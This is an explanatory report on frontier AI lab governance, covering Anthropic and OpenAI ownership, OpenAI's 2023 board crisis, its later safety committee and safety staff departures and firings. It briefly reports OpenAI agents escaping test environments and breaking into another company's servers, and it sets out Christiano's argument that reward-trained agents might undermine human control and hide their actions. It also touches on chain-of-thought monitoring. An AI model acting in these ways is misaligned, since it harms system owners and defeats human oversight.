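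Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before slight dilution from extra shares sold in the offering, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Neither company can vote these shares on general matters. Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

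OpenAI is still private. After its reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27%, the Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. New investors have since diluted those stakes. By early November 2026, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It wanted $20 billion and had to extend the round a month later, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026).

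OpenAI also filed confidential paperwork in June for a listing but hadn't decided when to go public. It said some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

Several investors own parts of more than one lab. The three financial firms in the last row appear in Forge Global's lists of investors in Anthropic's 2026 rounds, and all had earlier invested in OpenAI.

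| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | Sells computing capacity to both |
| Microsoft | Bought shares in November 2026 | About 27% in October 2025 | Sells computing capacity to both |
| Nvidia | Bought shares in November 2026 | Agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion | Makes chips that both use |
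| Google | 13.4% | No known stake | Owns Google DeepMind; bought a stake in 2015 in SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
| Sequoia, Altimeter, Fidelity | Invested in 2026 | Invested in earlier rounds | Sequoia also backs Irregular |

### Would common owners slow the race?

Some economists would expect these overlaps to make the labs less reckless. Suppose a rushed release would add $10 billion to the value of Lab A, $8 billion of it at the expense of Lab B. An investor with 10% of Lab A gains $1 billion. If the investor also owns 10% of Lab B, its net gain is only $200 million, and even a small chance of an accident that damages both labs could outweigh that. An owner of several labs would then prefer that they not rush releases.

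The best-known evidence for this idea comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied fares on US routes where the competing airlines had many of the same large shareholders. They assumed that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to each one's control. An airline's managers then care about a rival's profits with a weight of

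w = Σ (control of A × share of B) / Σ (control of A × share of A)

where each sum runs over the shareholders. Imagine that investor X has 10% of the shares and votes in both airlines, while investor Y has 20% of airline A alone, and everyone else's holding is tiny. The weight is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so A's managers treat a dollar earned by B as worth 20 cents to them. They have less reason to cut fares to win B's passengers.

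Azar and colleagues combined these weights with each airline's share of a route to measure how concentrated its ownership was. They found that fares on the average route were roughly 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. To test whether common ownership was the cause, they looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. Fares rose more on routes where the deal increased common ownership more.

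Critics object mainly that the measure includes the airlines' market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as a surge in demand. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that the link with fares came from the market shares rather than from ownership and control. An earlier study by Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Other economists doubt the mechanism, since it isn't obvious how a fund that owns a little of every airline would get a manager to raise fares on one route.

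Even if Azar and colleagues are right about airlines, their formula predicts little effect at Anthropic. If investor X in the example held only non-voting shares in A, its control would be zero, and so would the weight. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. They could still apply pressure through contracts, since suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

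Another difference from the airlines is that the labs' big shareholders are also their suppliers. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn money when labs buy more chips and computing capacity, so they might gain more from every lab growing fast than from any lab holding back.

### Valuations that depend on growth

Labs can face the same financial pressure without sharing an owner. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that pace its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and investors were valuing the company at about 22 times that amount. They presumably expected it to grow much larger. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the same pace.

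Some of the pressure comes from contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A release delayed past the end of a quarter could then cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Mowshowitz also interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If so, the business plan depends on one of the capabilities the safety frameworks treat as most dangerous.

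A rival's success can raise the pressure on everyone. OpenAI was trying to close its funding round just as Anthropic's filings gave investors detailed accounts to compare it with. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it can't easily ignore what investors conclude. This would be true even if the two companies shared no shareholders.

But successful fundraising can also relieve pressure. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its share sales, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, but soon after the listing Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. A lab short of cash might have found it harder to delay training.

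Changes in testing time could help distinguish the two arguments. If common owners soften the race, labs should leave more time for testing after deals that give them shareholders in common, such as Microsoft and Nvidia's November 2025 agreement to invest in Anthropic. The increase should be largest where those owners have votes. If growth is what matters, testing periods should shrink before funding rounds, listings and revenue deadlines, whoever owns the lab. Google DeepMind would make a useful comparison because its parent can fund it from the profits of other businesses. If its testing periods shrink when OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, product competition is a better explanation than the need to raise money.

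To run these comparisons, researchers would need to know when testers received each model, and the labs rarely publish those dates. There are so few labs that statistics may be weaker evidence than a single document, such as an investor's letter urging two labs to hold back or a board paper that ties a launch date to a funding condition.

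## How OpenAI's board lost to the people it oversaw in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. No other frontier lab's board is known to have used its strongest power in this way. The episode is unusually well documented because most of the people involved testified under oath for the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026.

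### The board's powers on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity and no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the directors could oversee the company only if its leadership kept them informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports from the trial. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's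 most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by signing a document, without a warning or a formal meeting, but a majority was hard to find. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, said in a deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

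Three of OpenAI's nine directors left during 2023 for unrelated reasons, and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. The departures accidentally gave Sutskever and the independent directors exactly the four votes they needed for a majority.

### From Friday to Wednesday

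*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before everyone else. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

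By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back, including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia, according to press reports. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let the deadline pass without doing so. They also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

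On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead hired a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had just told her why they thought he couldn't be chief executive.

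Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the whole board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

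The employees' letter, reproduced in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, had asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor as one of them. He was also reportedly on a list that investors drew up that weekend. Taylor may well have been a good choice, but both the staff and the funders had put him forward before he became chair of the board that oversees the company.

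### What 97% of the staff signed

The letter is usually reported as having 745 signatures from about 770 employees, though Field puts the number at more than 750. Employees kept signing after the letter first appeared, which probably explains the difference. Either figure is about 97% of employees.

It is less clear how many of the signatories would have left. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", but also that they would do so imminently unless the directors resigned. They risked little by signing, because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. As more people signed, even employees who agreed with the board had less reason to refuse, since staying would have meant working at a nearly empty company.

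Staff also had money at stake that week. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after Altman returned. We can't tell from the letter how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because their colleagues had.

### What the directors had been told

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed (live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale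 without notice to the directors.

Toner had made the same complaint in a 2024 podcast, accusing Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Field lists Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund among the things he allegedly failed to disclose.

Two other episodes concern the Deployment Safety Board, a group from OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to review new models before release. In the first, according to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its public release without the group's approval. An independent director heard about the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. If that is right, the group's review had failed as a check, and the directors found out by chance.

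The other episode involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model didn't need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. When asked in her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. McCauley also accused him of misleading others about whether the model needed a review, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. One account of her testimony also places this launch in India, which makes the two episodes easy to confuse.

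Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misreported legal advice, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo reached the public without a review. Schizer told the jury that no board should accept such a release, even if the model turned out to be safe, but Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume the facts. Sutskever had included the incident in a memo to the independent directors, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

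That 52-page memo was the fullest evidence the directors had. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wrote it at the independent directors' request, but most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He didn't ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He also repeated a story Murati had heard from another executive about why Altman had left his previous job, and didn't check it with that executive. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it didn't occur to him.

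The directors' two most senior witnesses, Sutskever and Murati, were less independent of each other than they looked. Where Sutskever was relying on Murati, his agreement with her was not further evidence. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the case against Altman didn't rest on hearsay alone, because the directors also spoke to Murati themselves, and both she and Sutskever had dealt with Altman directly for years.

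Altman testified that "I was not trying to deceive the Board," according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and attributed the crisis to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that under cross-examination he acknowledged that people he had worked with had called him deceptive, but maintained that he was trustworthy.

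### A verdict about dates

Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims without deciding whether they were true. Musk said he would appeal.

Many of the witnesses had personal or financial reasons to remember events a certain way. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the crisis, and Murati now runs a competing startup. Zilis has four children with Musk. Sutskever still owns a large stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The documents from the time are better evidence because nobody wrote them for the trial. One is a list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities that Murati gave Altman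 in September 2022, more than a year before the board acted.

### Money, candour and a rushed job

One common account is that a safety check worked until financial pressure overrode it. The timing supports this. Investors began lobbying within a day, a share sale was pending, and Microsoft offered to hire the whole workforce. Toner testified that the problems with Altman were "exacerbated by relationships with investors".

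But money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever said under oath that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive. Someone who believed in OpenAI's mission and owned no shares could also have wanted to save the company.

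It is not clear that the directors fired Altman over safety. Murati called her own criticisms of him "completely management related". Toner said the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, not a single incident, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). She said the board was not mainly worried about the safety of ChatGPT.

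OpenAI's directors depended on what Altman and his staff reported. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. Directors with such doubts can't oversee safety, even if none of the statements they doubt concerned a dangerous model. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was founded to build).

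A less flattering account of the directors is that firing Altman was legitimate but they handled it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and Murati said their process was neither trustworthy nor transparent. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted her remark against the board in their letter.

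The directors were poorly prepared partly because they needed secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them. The directors could hardly consult senior staff or Microsoft without Altman finding out. Secrecy helped them win the vote, but it left almost nobody else ready to defend the decision.

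A better explanation might not have saved the board. The best evidence is that Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and had supplied most of it, both signed the letter. Toner faulted Murati for waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". If Murati had told the staff on Friday why she had gone to the board, some of them might have hesitated. She told the directors that she wanted them to justify the decision, while they were counting on her support to give it legitimacy.

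### The investigation without a written report

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, with Taylor and Summers supervising. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the company's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but in haste and without hearing Altman's side, and the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

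The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never released a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the incoming directors were briefed orally, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened.

Outsiders cannot check the investigation's conclusion against the evidence, as the second team of inspectors could in Gujarat. A director who joins OpenAI today would also need a written record to learn what the old board thought it had found. There can still be good reasons to keep an investigation like this private, since witnesses may speak more freely and a detailed report would have helped anyone suing OpenAI. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

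### Why legal power wasn't enough

The four directors kept their legal power throughout the five days. No court blocked Altman's dismissal, and the bylaws didn't change. Even after Sutskever switched sides, the other three could have refused to resign.

The directors gave way because they could dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't stop the staff from leaving. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models there, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner had a point that a nonprofit doesn't have to preserve its subsidiary in all circumstances, but holding firm might have left the directors in control of a company without staff while the danger they worried about grew elsewhere.

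A regulator doesn't have this weakness because its authority, unlike a board's, isn't limited to one company. If Boeing's engineers had all joined a competitor in 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration would still have decided whether that competitor's aircraft could fly.

In the earlier arithmetic, a dismissal works in series, because it lasts only if several groups all accept it. Suppose those groups are the interim chief executive, most of the staff and the main funder, and each independently accepts a dismissal 80% of the time. The dismissal then lasts 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of the time. The directors might therefore consider themselves a working check even though their decision has little better than an even chance of lasting.

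These numbers are invented, and in practice the groups don't decide independently. When the company's value is rising fast, staff with shares to sell and a funder with billions invested both have the most to lose from a dismissal, so they are likely to refuse together. The company also has the most reason to hurry its releases at that time, so the board may be weakest in the same months as the testers.

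### What OpenAI changed

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman.

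The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee firmer legal backing. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors can weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, let this go ahead on conditions. Among them:

- The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
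- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board and can order safety measures, up to halting a release.
- The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors get.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, with no seat on the company's board.

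OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer cited their oversight as a reason to trust the Foundation. The attorneys general are a check that staff can't defeat by threatening to join Microsoft, as they did with the board in 2023.

The SSC's power is also easier to use than its predecessor's. Employees lose far less from a one-month delay to a model than from the removal of a chief executive popular with investors, so they are less likely to revolt over it. But the committee still has to hear about a problem in time, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework executives decide on a launch and it goes ahead unless the directors step in. News reports often credit the committee with the final word on new models instead, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) does.

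How often the committee has stepped in is unknown. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. He told the jury in May 2026 that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. If the executives ever misled the committee, its members would be in the same position as the old board. The Foundation could then only replace the people in charge, at a company whose employees now own far more valuable shares than they did in 2023.

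### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center.

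In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, released the day he joined, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these numbers as a rough expression of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

His reasoning has two parts. First, AI may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Those systems would then build better ones, and capabilities might rise very fast. Second, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

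Christiano doesn't believe OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could lower it substantially if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development if necessary. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

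Paul Christiano's appointment came while OpenAI was being criticized because its agents had escaped their test environments. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) described it as a political signal that was not reassuring. It may partly be that, but it also fills a gap in expertise. HBOS's directors couldn't question the reports they received on the bank's loans because hardly any of them knew banking. Christiano can read a safety report and notice which experiment is missing. But he can't by himself make executives show him the report early, or outvote directors who disagree with him about what it means.

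### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, designed a different structure. A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, whereas Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the company's directors. The trustees can also remove the directors they elect, but they have no direct power over executives, so they would have to rely on those directors to dismiss a chief executive they had lost confidence in.

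| Body | Strongest power | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff and funders, by leaving or withdrawing support |
| OpenAI's SSC since October 2025 | Halt a release | Executives who don't tell it enough; colleagues on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors | Founders and employees, by voting together |

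Anthropic's trust has used its power to elect directors, including Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic's executives welcomed both, so neither election tested whether the trust could prevail over management. There is no publicly known case of the trustees electing a director whom management opposed, or of the directors they elected overruling the chief executive on a question of safety. It is not yet clear whether the trust would fare better than OpenAI's board did in a conflict with management.

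OpenAI's staff had no formal say in who sat on the board in 2023, and they learned they had a veto only by threatening to leave. Anthropic is more candid about the problem in one respect, because its founders and employees have a written veto that the directors and trustees can at least plan for. But Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and a rival would probably be just as glad to hire them.

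The two companies have also drawn on the same small group of experts. Christiano was one of the trust's first trustees, until he left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. METR, which evaluates both companies' models, began as a team at his Alignment Research Center. He has worked in or helped to create an external evaluator, a government institute and the oversight bodies of two competing labs. He is well qualified to sit on the SSC, but if he and the people he has worked with are wrong about which dangers to look for, all of these organizations could miss the same ones.

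## What the loss of safety staff does to boards and evaluators

Christiano may notice that a safety report leaves out an experiment, but he still depends on a frontier lab's safety staff to run the tests and write up the results for its risk committee and board. Safety staff also deal with external evaluators, who need someone inside the company to explain its systems and find the right records. If safety staff leave or stop speaking freely, directors and evaluators can lose information while keeping all their formal powers. This would be a cascade, in which one layer fails because another has.

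In the earlier example of a cascade, the safety team missed 10% of dangers and the board failed to act on 10% of those it heard about, so 19% got through. Suppose the team loses experienced people and starts missing 30%. The share that gets through almost doubles, to 37%, even though the directors are as diligent as before.

Staff can also tell directors what executives leave out, as an employee reportedly did about the GPT-4 test in India. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the memo against Altman, was both a director and a leader of OpenAI's safety research. After he lost his seat in November 2023, the board had no machine-learning researcher until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.

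### Teams dissolved and rebuilt since 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, and both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised share.

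The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for human-level AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Other changes went in both directions:

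| Date | Change at OpenAI | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment | Its work would continue across the research teams |
| July 2024 | Moved Aleksander Madry from head of Preparedness to a research project | New leaders would unify safety work |
| September 2024 | Created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam | The team would promote the company's mission inside and outside OpenAI |
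| October 2024 | Disbanded AGI Readiness | It supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry |
| February 2026 | Disbanded Mission Alignment and made Achiam chief futurist | Routine reorganisation |
| February 2026 | Hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head Preparedness | More powerful models would need matching safeguards |
| July 2026 | Disbanded Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | Senior staff in existing teams each cover a subject |

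When a team closes just after its leader leaves, we can't infer much about the cause from the order of events. The company may have had nobody else to run the team, or the leader may have left because the company had stopped supporting it. Leike gave the second explanation for Superalignment.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for spreading safety specialists across the company. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may see a problem months before a separate team would. But she may also report to a manager who wants the model released. In the three lines model, she has moved from the risk function into operating work, and like the banks' risk staff, she may come to share the views of the people she checks. A separate team also has a leader who can take its findings to the board, which is harder for ten specialists in ten groups.

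Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left the company. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff, from the trial, may also be right, since Kokotajlo was counting a narrower group. Most of the 200 may work on the safety of today's products.

Other labs have reorganised too. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Google DeepMind instead created an organisation for AI safety and alignment in February 2024. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead research similar to his work at OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and said in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

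### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

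Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares, and reported that the company could also bar former employees from tender offers. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

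Such an agreement can silence many people at once. It probably has the strongest effect on the best informed, because people who have spent years at a lab know more about it than recent hires and usually have far more vested shares to lose.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also included these clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. In response, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and new SSC.

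### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

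OpenAI had also recruited all three. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Before joining OpenAI, they had started work on a paper about monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They argued that reading this reasoning can help catch dangerous behaviour, but that this might not be possible with future models.

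OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" on 9 October and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It has not publicly described the information or said who received it.

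The day before, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

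Each of them described a different situation:

- **Korbak** wrote on social media that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. The letter says the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its rules as it went.
- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to act. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
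- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing materials, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with directors and senior executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a corporation.

More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over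 Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs, which they deny.

The two sides may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. Balesni says he removed the sensitive parts of the materials before sharing them, so the question could be whether he removed enough and whose permission he needed. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle, because neither side can use a deleted message to show whether anyone leaked a secret.

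OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher it dismissed in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had checked it for sensitive information before sharing it. He had also sent directors a memo criticising OpenAI's security. The company said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

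Labs have secrets worth protecting, and a researcher's good intentions don't make an unapproved channel safe. In a separate case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. But OpenAI's staff would know what they could still discuss with METR if the company had told them which kinds of contact broke the rules.

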